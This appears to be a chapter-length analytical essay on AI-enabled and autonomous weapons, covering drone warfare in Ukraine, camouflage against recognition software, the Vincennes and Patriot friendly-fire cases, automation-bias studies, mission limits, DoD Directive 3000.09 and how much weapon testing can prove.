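In spring 2026 Ukraine began large-scale attacks on Russian supply lorries far behind the front, using AI-assisted drones such as the American-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, counts for May alone 130 strikes on logistics vehicles that analysts could assess. The count omits how many drones Ukraine launched, so it cannot give a hit rate. According to RSIS, Russian jamming had not kept pace with guidance that needs no radio link. That month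 Russia also suffered its first monthly net loss of territory in years, which RSIS attributes partly to the drones.

Nets over the roads, or mobile gun teams along them, would be expensive over such distances. By June, some Russian units had painted lorries with bold zebra stripes meant to confuse the drones' recognition software. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, quotes Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, as saying the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". He told RFE/RL that a person can easily see through the disguise, but engineers would have to retrain the software on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern, and RFE/RL had already seen a lorry with black and white swirls.

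The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* suggests that the paint is meant to defeat the AI's search for targets. A Hornet's operator reportedly selects an object, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it. Once the operator has selected a striped lorry, the drone only has to follow it. An operator watching one video feed could still spot the lorry, but one overseeing several drones depends on the AI to point out objects and may never look at the right screen in time.

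So the software's weakness matters more as each person supervises more drones. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage, that Ukraine keeps adapting, and that a human always authorises strikes. Brave1 would not discuss specifics, so there is no public measure of how well the stripes worked or how fast Ukraine responded to them.

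### Retraining during the war

In 2022, according to CSIS, a team of volunteers trained models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads to track Russian columns. The models lost most of their use when Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and no longer drove freely along those roads. The team was later called Avengers and absorbed into the Ministry of Defence. Another story sometimes told about 2022, that Ukraine retrained a recognition model after Russia introduced new camouflage, has no clear public source.

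The enemy's retreat had made the old models obsolete, although nobody had tried to fool them. The team turned to drone footage, which showed vehicles from other angles, at other sizes and in varying quality. Solving this changed-inputs problem took more than new images. Avengers wrote common rules for labelling, built a large shared dataset, and kept a separate set of test images showing the same tank in different colours, in bushes or under a net. It also found that several small models, each for a particular kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model. CSIS doesn't say how long this took.

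The timing is clearer for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the software, and can then update every station remotely. Most of that week is spent waiting for the enemy to fly the new drone often enough, so faster computers would barely shorten it.

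*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a similar American experience with Maven. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm had got worse as the weather changed. It still worked, and it took regular users to see that it could do better. The soldiers went to the developers, who improved its performance across different weather. The corps had arranged for such fixes by working in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, with the programmers present at exercises.

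Russia has built a different system for getting feedback from soldiers to engineers. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that civilian engineers and volunteers try out designs in garage-like workshops, and the state pays to mass-produce those that succeed in combat. Private drone schools test new equipment while teaching people to use it, and report faults to the makers. The Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, came out of this system.

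### Interceptor drones

Guns rarely hit cheap drones, and missiles cost too much to use against them, so both sides have built small drones that intercept other drones. By mid-2026 Ukraine had been fielding AI-enabled interceptors for more than a year, most of them from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Russia's interceptor, the Yolka, carries no explosive and destroys its target by ramming it. Russia designed it for the front and later adapted it to protect the rear against larger drones.

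An interceptor can recognise its target more easily than a drone that hunts vehicles, because the sky contains few civilians and little clutter, and radar or a person usually finds the target first. It still shares some weaknesses with other vision systems. Meduza reports that the Yolka works less well when its crew launches it towards the sun. Interceptors also have a short range, so a country needs a great many trained crews to cover the routes that drones might take.

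When Russia's long-range Geran drones first appeared, Ukrainian troops improvised a way to detect them by sound, strapping networked mobile phones to poles and trees with the microphones switched on. Nobody had listed this method beforehand, and at first it needed no new AI. Purpose-built sensors such as Zvook's followed.

Russia has made its drones harder to find and intercept. It routes long-range drones close to the ground, where radar sees them late. Molloy describes a Molniya that carries a smaller FPV drone part of the way and then releases it, so defenders face a second target of a different size and speed. The first Geran-type drone confirmed in combat with a camera, an AI module and radio control dates from June 2025, according to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. In 2026 Russia presented the Geran-4, which uses machine vision to find targets.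 A camera and a radio link would let an operator change the drone's course in flight, though Frontliner describes them as a step in Russia's use of AI, not as a reply to interceptors.

Russia has the same problem in defence. Its defence minister, Andrei Belousov, promised a layered anti-drone system across the whole country by November 2026. Ukraine already had a system built on the same principles, and Meduza judged that it still could not protect the troops or the rear.

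### What speed is worth

The earlier formula for the share of time in which a force is up to date can be extended to hit rates. Suppose a force hits 70 per cent of its targets until the enemy changes its method, which cuts the rate to 30 per cent until a fix arrives. With a change every $D$ days and a fix after $U$ days ($U\le D$), the average in per cent is

$$\bar h = 70-(70-30)\frac{U}{D}.$$

If the enemy changes its methods every 30 days, a team that takes 5 days to adapt averages a hit rate of about 63 per cent, and a team that takes 20 days averages about 43 per cent. For a force that launches 1,000 drones a month, those rates mean about 633 and 433 hits. A machine that adapted instantly would score 700, which is 67 more than the 5-day team and 267 more than the 20-day team. On these numbers, the case for machines that adapt without people is strong mainly where the people are slow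 or the enemy changes very often.

The model assumes that the enemy makes changes on a fixed schedule. An enemy who changes the paint once the old pattern stops working is instead responding to the fix. If Russia needed 10 days after each fix to introduce something new, the cycle would last $U+10$ days.

| Time to find a fix | Average if the enemy changes every 30 days | Average if the enemy changes 10 days after each fix |
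|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 5 days | 63% | 57% |
| 10 days | 57% | 50% |
| 20 days | 43% | 43% |

A faster fix still helps in the last column, but by less, because it also brings on the next change sooner. Cutting the time from 20 days to 5 adds 13 percentage points there, compared with 20 in the other column.

$U$ includes the time it takes to notice the change. A unit that launches five drones a day with a hit rate of 70 per cent would get at most one hit on only 3 per cent of days. If the hit rate fell to 30 per cent, that would happen on more than half of days. Its crews would probably suspect something within two or three days, provided they could see the results.

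Autonomy can take that information away. A pilot who loses a drone to jamming usually knows when and roughly where it happened, but a drone with no radio link sends back no video and leaves no operator's log. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) raises this problem in connection with legal reviews. The missing information also slows adaptation. If the lack of video added ten days to a 5-day fix, the average in the 30-day case would fall from 63 to 50 per cent. An army could recover some of the information by sending reconnaissance drones to watch, but they need a link of their own.

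### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The first of the two attacks that news reports have called fully autonomous took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, but became public only on 10 June 2026. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input, in what their users called "Terminator mode". *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) gives the toll as at least two combatants.

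The only source for the story is the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who has an interest in showing what such drones can do. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine officially does not field systems that select and attack targets without a person, and also bans AI in the final stage of an interception. That ban is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's open purchases of terminal guidance, so the official position may not be a reliable guide to practice.

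If the account is true, people chose the area, the moment and the drones, and the software chose whom to hit. Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "we know everything will be dead". This implies that someone had already decided that everyone there was an enemy, which removes the hardest part of target recognition. That decision might have been reasonable for a field on the front line, but he has not said publicly who made it, how they checked for civilians or Ukrainian soldiers, or what the software would have done if someone had tried to surrender.

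The attack also provides little evidence of how well such drones cope with something new. Ten drones killed at least two people in a place chosen because it suited them, and no one has reported how many drones missed or what they missed.

Russia has likely gone beyond a single trial and fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, according to the CSIS study of Russia. Ukrainian engineers who examined intercepted V2Us found computers able to run recognition software, but no equipment that would let an operator control the drones. The drones selected targets themselves and flew in groups, using visual markings to stay together. They also caused civilian casualties, and Russia kept developing them.

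### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence that no one was steering the drone. It was a Molniya in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Wrecks of Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals. They also contained a small Nvidia computer. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that this computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resellers.

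This is better evidence than there is for the Bakhmut attack, since reporters photographed the computers in two wrecks and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But the photographs do not show the drone that killed the three people, and the account of its software comes from Ukrainian officials. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote the study behind the hit rates, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

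Operators had chosen the petrol station and sent the drone there. On the way it compared the ground below with stored images of the terrain, and near the end it was to find a propane tank, which it had been trained to recognise. But it failed to clear a building beside the station and exploded near people who were sheltering. The software may have chosen its target as its makers intended, and the deaths came from a flying error. A pilot with a working video link might have steered round the building, although pilots also crash.

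It is unclear whether the drone was an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. If the operators selected that station and the drone chose only where to hit it, the drone resembles a guided missile that chooses its own aim point. If it would have attacked any propane tank it found, it was autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz takes the second view, writing that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. The published descriptions of the code include the kinds of object it recognised, but not whether the drone would have attacked a propane tank in the next street.

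The code is public knowledge partly because some of the drones failed to explode and the Russians had not encrypted the computer. Ukrainian experts could read which targets the software had been trained to attack. The wreckage also gave them a copy of the software to practise against, as KataGo's attackers had of KataGo. Russia can change the software before the next attack, but only if it knows or assumes that Ukraine has read the old version.

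Both sides were still experimenting with autonomous weapons. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Reports of the Ukrainian tests mention no deaths.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Perhaps nobody did, but the operators are also responsible for deaths they could have foreseen. They chose a petrol station in a city as the target, and could have foreseen that people would be there, whatever the drone did in its last few seconds.

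## When human judgement is slow, overloaded or wrong

People who want a person to approve each attack usually expect that person to notice when conditions have changed and to respond better than the machine would. The person can do this only if they have time to think. They also need information that the machine lacks, because someone who sees only the machine's conclusion can do little except agree with it. They must understand the machine's limits well enough to know when to doubt it, and they need the power to intervene, through controls that do what they expect.

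A weapon can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. An operator with an abort button has the power to intervene, but not enough time if the button must be pressed within three seconds. An analyst may have all day to study a picture and still not understand the software well enough to know that it does badly in snow.

### An airliner over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and displays. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The US military was investigating itself and did not have the airliner's flight recorder, but the ship's tapes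 conflict with the crew's testimony on crucial points.

The crew of Vincennes was in its first battle, firing at Iranian gunboats, when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend. A crew member checked the civil flight timetable, but the airliner had left 27 minutes late. The flight was routine, but identifying it in the middle of a gun battle, with tools that the Navy had designed mainly for the open ocean, was unfamiliar.

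According to the tapes, the aircraft climbed steadily and sent only one identification code throughout, a type that civil aircraft use and military aircraft can also use. The operator handling identification briefly picked up another code, which the ship's crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had selected the airliner on a console as it left the airport, but the identification equipment did not follow it. For almost 90 seconds, the equipment stayed set to receive signals from near Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the second code.

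The report of an F-14 spread through the control room. In the half minute before the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although that crew member's console would have shown it climbing. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking their own console. Rogers had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. He fired when the aircraft was about ten nautical miles away.

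Some people had the right idea. One officer on Vincennes jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, the captain judged the aircraft no threat, and two of the crew took it for an airliner carrying pilgrims. Sides was not in the gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for the ship.

Navy medical specialists suggested that the crew member who reported the descent had fallen into "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously fitting new data to a preconceived story. Ramos's platoon may have done something similar in Khowst. Extra information helps people adapt only if it is relevant to the case in front of them. People on Vincennes had information that Aegis lacked, such as the warnings about the holiday weekend, but it made the wrong story more convincing.

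According to the inquiry, Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. The senior officers who reviewed its findings disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield was still approaching and had ignored repeated warnings.

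Aegis measured the airliner's height and speed correctly, but it left identification to people, and Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised it as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. The inquiry therefore doesn't support the version of the case sometimes told, in which the machine was right and people overruled it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives this version, stating that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. A machine programmed to shoot at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and didn't answer would have fired too.

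### The Patriot batteries

Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, made the first mistake in a friendly-fire incident during the 2003 Iraq war. Its computers classify what the radar detects and show the results to operators as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. On 22 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*.

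The British inquiry blamed the mistake partly on the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. According to the summary copied in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, programmers had based the criteria on the many kinds of these missiles available worldwide, when they should have used the known threat from Iraq. The criteria were so broad that the Tornado met them by starting its descent to the airfield. The Tornado also failed to answer the Patriot's coded request for identification. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power while appearing to the crew to work normally.

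The operator had less than ten seconds to decide, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group that draws on a 2017 study of Patriot by John Hawley. The battery was also working alone because of its communications equipment, so its crew had little information to check the icon on the screen against. The British minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the crew followed its rules for self-defence, and listed the failed identification equipment among the contributory factors (Caplin, 2004). The American investigation also found that the crew had kept to the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A person made the decision, but did so by applying a rule to the computer's classification, much as software would have done.

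After this the Army ordered Patriot launchers to stay on standby, so that the system could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. Less than two weeks after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot again treated a friendly aircraft as a threat, shooting down a US Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot. The officer directing the engagement had ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the change made the system fire automatically. According to Hawley's study, as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

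Training had left the crews poorly prepared for a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the two shootdowns at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war. That percentage rests on very few cases, since it fits a total of two aircraft and the nine missiles that Patriot probably shot down. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel later concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. That advice looks incomplete given the F/A-18 shootdown, because the Army had just given people a greater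 part when an officer fired by accident, using a control that did more than the officer expected.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested for the first kind of error among about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

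Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were their own country's or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they played ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether to describe the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

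People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and there were only two possible answers, so it should have contradicted about half of all first answers. If people rarely changed an answer that the advice confirmed, they must have switched in nearly half of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

Knowledge of AI made a modest difference. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. People who had done well during practice also changed their answers less often. These figures measure reliance, not error, because half of the advice was correct.

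In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent.

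The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for a less tested one, while the public barely distinguished between the two. A weapon's supervisor needs this kind of understanding. It may come from military training, but the study can't show that, because the cadets were also better at the task and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The study also didn't test the cadets in combat.

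The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, the expected total is about 524 easier rounds with advice, and the study counts 516. Since it treats any unchanged answer as a rejection, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer when the AI agreed would count as distrusting the AI.

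### Twelve thousand identifications a week

Human approval can become a formality if too few people share the work of checking targets. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week and that people still validate the targets, but it doesn't say how many people do this.

A week has 604,800 seconds. If $R$ reviewers are on duty at every hour of the day and night, and each item needs one reviewer, the time available per item is

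$$t=\frac{604{,}800\,R}{12{,}000}=50.4\,R \text{ seconds}.$$

The staffing in the table is assumed, and so is the busy hour, in which a tenth of the week's items arrive at once.

| Reviewers on duty (assumed) | Average time per item | Time per item in the busy hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 4 minutes 12 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 20 | 16 minutes 48 seconds | 1 minute |

Keeping one post filled around the clock takes four people working 42 hours a week, so five posts need a staff of 20. A staff that size has enough time to examine each of the 12,000 weekly items properly, so the total alone is not evidence of rubber-stamping. Peak hours are more worrying, because a big attack produces many targets at once, when a mistake is most likely to endanger friendly troops.

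An army can cope with this by checking fewer items. Munitions are scarce, so most of the 12,000 items will never become targets, and reviewers can concentrate on those a commander wants to attack. The army can also hold off attacking anything that nobody has had time to check, unless waiting is dangerous, as it is with an approaching drone. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy Russian drones without a person approving each target, and The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents.

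### When a check is worth having

Even with enough time, a reviewer can make results worse. Suppose that a share $p$ of the machine's recommendations are wrong, and that the reviewer catches a share $c$ of the wrong ones but also rejects a share $r$ of the right ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the review helps only when

$$p\,c>(1-p)\,r.$$

If a machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer does more harm than good once they reject more than about 2.6 per cent of its correct recommendations. If snow or a new disguise raises the machine's error rate to 30 per cent and the reviewer still catches half of the errors, that limit rises to about 21 per cent. A reviewer who does more harm than good in ordinary conditions may therefore be well worth having when conditions change.

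The limit also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong attack is 20 times as bad as a missed target, and the original 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of those errors is worth having even if they also reject half of the good recommendations.

Unfortunately, $c$ can fall just when it matters. If the reviewer sees only the image that fooled the software, the same image may fool the reviewer. Long periods without errors can also lower $c$. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. After a weapon has worked well for months, its operators come to see checking as wasted effort, and they may then miss the errors that appear when the enemy changes something.

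### Autonomy, better support or neither

The Department of Defense inquiry into Vincennes recommended changes that would leave people in charge and make their work easier, though advocates of autonomy can point to the incident as proof that frightened people misread good data. The ship's large screens couldn't show altitude, so the inquiry recommended adding it. It also recommended making the identification equipment follow whichever aircraft an operator had selected, holding exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, and relieving the captain's air-defence adviser of a second job on the radio.

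Training alone might not have been enough. Vincennes had the highest readiness rating, and two months earlier its crew had practised picking out attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic in the Philippines. Better displays look more promising. Rogers had under four minutes, but it takes about a second to read from a screen whether an aircraft is climbing or descending.

The case for better support is strong when people have some time and when training, equipment or a lighter workload could reduce their errors. Autonomy is the better choice only if the expected harm is lower when the machine decides alone than when people decide with the best support that an army could realistically give them. Showing that a machine would do better than the crew of the Vincennes did on its worst day is not enough. Autonomy could plausibly meet this test for an interceptor facing a mass of drones in an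 almost empty sky, where approval takes too long and there is little else to hit.

The Tornado case supports neither argument, because a better-trained operator could have done little in ten seconds and a fully automatic Patriot would have fired for the same reason the crew did. The useful changes were to the machine and the systems around it, such as narrower criteria, reliable identification equipment and a link to people who knew which aircraft were returning. Until a battery has those, it may be safer to forbid it to fire at that class of target near a friendly airfield and accept some risk to the battery.

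Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to guarantee operators at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for defences that can't wait. They rely partly on research on drivers of automated cars, which suggests that people understand very little of a situation in under three seconds and keep improving until about seven. But they also write that an operator with ten seconds or less can't properly assess and override a recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second minimum. The rule would have made no difference to Rogers, who had minutes, and Patriot might well have qualified for an exception.

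When an engagement moves too fast for people to think, they can still adapt before the next one. The Army did so quickly after the Tornado incident, but its new procedure relied on every officer knowing what "ready" would do while the system was set to fire automatically.

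## Testing, limits and the decision to deploy

When nobody can intervene after launch, people must decide beforehand how to use the weapon. Deveraux's claim that people are always in control depends on those decisions being informed, because a commander who doesn't know where a weapon works cannot choose a sensible place to send it. Tests show how the weapon behaves in certain conditions, and limits on the mission can keep it close to those conditions.

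### Limits on a mission

According to Deveraux, a UN group of government experts concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target autonomous weapons can engage, and the duration, area and scale of their use. Each limit reduces a weapon's exposure to unfamiliar situations in a different way.

Suppose civilian vehicles are spread over an area $A$ at a density $\rho$, and more drive in at a rate $\lambda$. During a search of length $T$, the weapon passes about $N=\rho A+\lambda T$ of them. If its recogniser wrongly flags a share $f$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

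$$1-(1-f)^{N}.$$

The table applies this to the munition that hunts tanks in a farming valley. It assumes two civilian vehicles per square kilometre by day, 30 more arriving each hour, a tenth of that traffic at night, and $f=2$ per cent.

| Mission | Civilian vehicles passed | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 25 square kilometres, 40 minutes, by day | 70 | 76% |
| 10 square kilometres, 10 minutes, by day | 25 | 40% |
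| 10 square kilometres, 10 minutes, at night | 2.5 | 5% |

A smaller area also contains fewer kinds of object, and the staff can inspect most of it with a reconnaissance drone before the launch. A short search leaves less time for their information to go out of date. If the munition searches for ten minutes straight after the reconnaissance, a harvest that begins two hours later won't affect it. Time limits are easier to enforce than area limits because the weapon needs only a clock. To stay inside an area, it has to track its position, and electronic warfare can interfere with that.

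Limits on target type change $f$ rather than $N$. A military radar, for example, sends out signals that farm vehicles do not. Deveraux suggests that the Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. He would not restrict the weapons to easily distinguished targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, because this would make them much less useful. Even that rule would not exclude every civilian vehicle, since many bulldozers run on tracks.

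A limit on the number of attacks matters because every copy of the software makes the same mistakes. Suppose an army has 50 munitions and the enemy has a new disguise that sends 70 per cent of attacks to the wrong object. If the army launches them all at once, about 35 attacks go wrong. If it launches five and waits, the chance that all five go right is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2 per cent. Provided somebody can observe the results, the staff will almost certainly see a problem and can hold back the other 45.

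All these limits reduce military effectiveness, and an enemy can learn them. If the munitions search for targets only at night, the tanks can move by day, and the commander will then want to relax the limit that kept the farmers safe.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing only against targets that take no countermeasures would not satisfy this. The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still allowing the weapon to complete its mission. It doesn't require the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would meet that standard. It specifies no number of trials or maximum failure rate, but has a senior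 official oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. At the second review the officials must verify, among other things, that:

- the tests covered possible enemy actions;
- trained operators can understand the controls;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon;
- someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings, its data and its use;
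- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The last requirement makes sense only if the drafters expected tests to miss something.

The senior review exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. Most of these defences work in fairly familiar conditions, though Patriot's two friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003 show that they can still make fatal mistakes. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines, so it would not cover the CAPTOR, Deveraux's best precedent for launching a weapon at an unknown target.

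A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that the officials approved. If only the enemy changes, monitoring is supposed to reveal that the weapon needs more tests. Commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing, but the directive sets no deadline for those extra tests.

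Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials apply all this. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon fails each trial with probability $p$, independently of the other trials. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below 1 per cent need enough trials that a weapon with a 1 per cent failure rate would rarely pass:

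$$0.99^{n}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

They therefore need 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need 473 in total to reach the same conclusion. For small rates, when no trial fails, 3 divided by the number of trials gives a good estimate of the highest failure rate consistent with the results.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed |
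|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

An army that uses a weapon 1,000 times at a 1 per cent failure rate should expect about ten failures. It is expensive to show through live trials that a weapon fails less often than this, especially if each trial destroys the munition.

The bound also holds only for the mixture of conditions in the trials. If all 299 took place in clear weather and a fifth of real missions take place in snow, the record is compatible with a failure rate of 1 per cent in clear weather and 100 per cent in snow. The overall rate could then be as high as

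$$0.8\times 1\%+0.2\times 100\%=20.8\%.$$

Testers could spread 300 trials over ten conditions, but 30 trials without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 9.5 per cent in each condition. Conditions also occur together. Five kinds of weather, four of light, six of terrain and five known countermeasures make 600 combinations, and testing each combination 299 times would take 179,400 trials.

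Simulators can run that many trials, but the resulting bound applies only to the failure rate of a simulated weapon against simulated enemies. Engineers can also reduce the number of trials by assuming that a weapon that copes with two changes separately will cope with both together. This assumption is risky because, in the tests on simulated robot arms, policies that coped with each change alone usually failed under certain combinations.

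### An enemy who chooses after the test

After its repair, the Go program KataGo beat the first adversary 1,000 times in a row, so by the calculation above its chance of losing to that adversary was below about 0.3 per cent. That bound was correct for the first adversary but did not apply to new ones, and the next adversary beat KataGo in nearly every game.

Weapons testers face the same difficulty, because they estimate the weapon's average failure rate over a list of countermeasures, while an enemy who has watched the weapon looks for the conditions in which it is most likely to fail.

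More trials give a better estimate of average performance, but they don't show how the weapon will handle a countermeasure that wasn't tested. No finite list of countermeasures can be complete, because the enemy chooses some of them after the tests end and in response to the weapon. The directive makes the task manageable by requiring only "practicable" countermeasures, but testers still have to think of them. The Marines fooled a system by hiding under a cardboard box, a practicable countermeasure that its developers had not trained it to handle.

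The best available remedy is to pay people to attack the weapon and let them change their methods as they learn. Their result is easier to interpret as a measure of the effort needed to find a weakness than as a failure rate. If six specialists with a copy of the software found no serious weakness in three months, a commander would have some idea of how hard an enemy might have to work. That result also becomes less useful over time, because an enemy that recovers a copy of the software, as Ukraine did from unexploded Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, can search it for as long as it likes.

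Soldiers have untested weaknesses too, since no army tests them on every possible ruse. Missy Cummings, the engineer who proposed dividing work between people and machines by uncertainty, argued in 2019 that human control is a poor safeguard because people make so many targeting mistakes under stress. Her article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?*, proposes instead that a weapon that recognises targets for itself should have to perform better in rigorous tests than people do in similar circumstances.

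Her standard has the advantage of being measurable, and it can be easy to meet. If soldiers misidentify 16 per cent of tanks, as in the comparison with Project Maven, 18 trials without an error would be enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon does better. The difficulty is in comparing them in "similar circumstances". A weapon could easily beat soldiers in clear weather but do worse than them in snow or against a new disguise, so testers would have to compare the two in difficult conditions as well. They would also have to give the soldiers their normal options, such as using a radio or waiting.

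### Deveraux's four pillars

Cummings wants to certify weapons, while Deveraux wants to certify people. Deveraux thinks the directive covers development well but offers little guidance to a commander about to use a weapon. The four main parts of his proposed rules are certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

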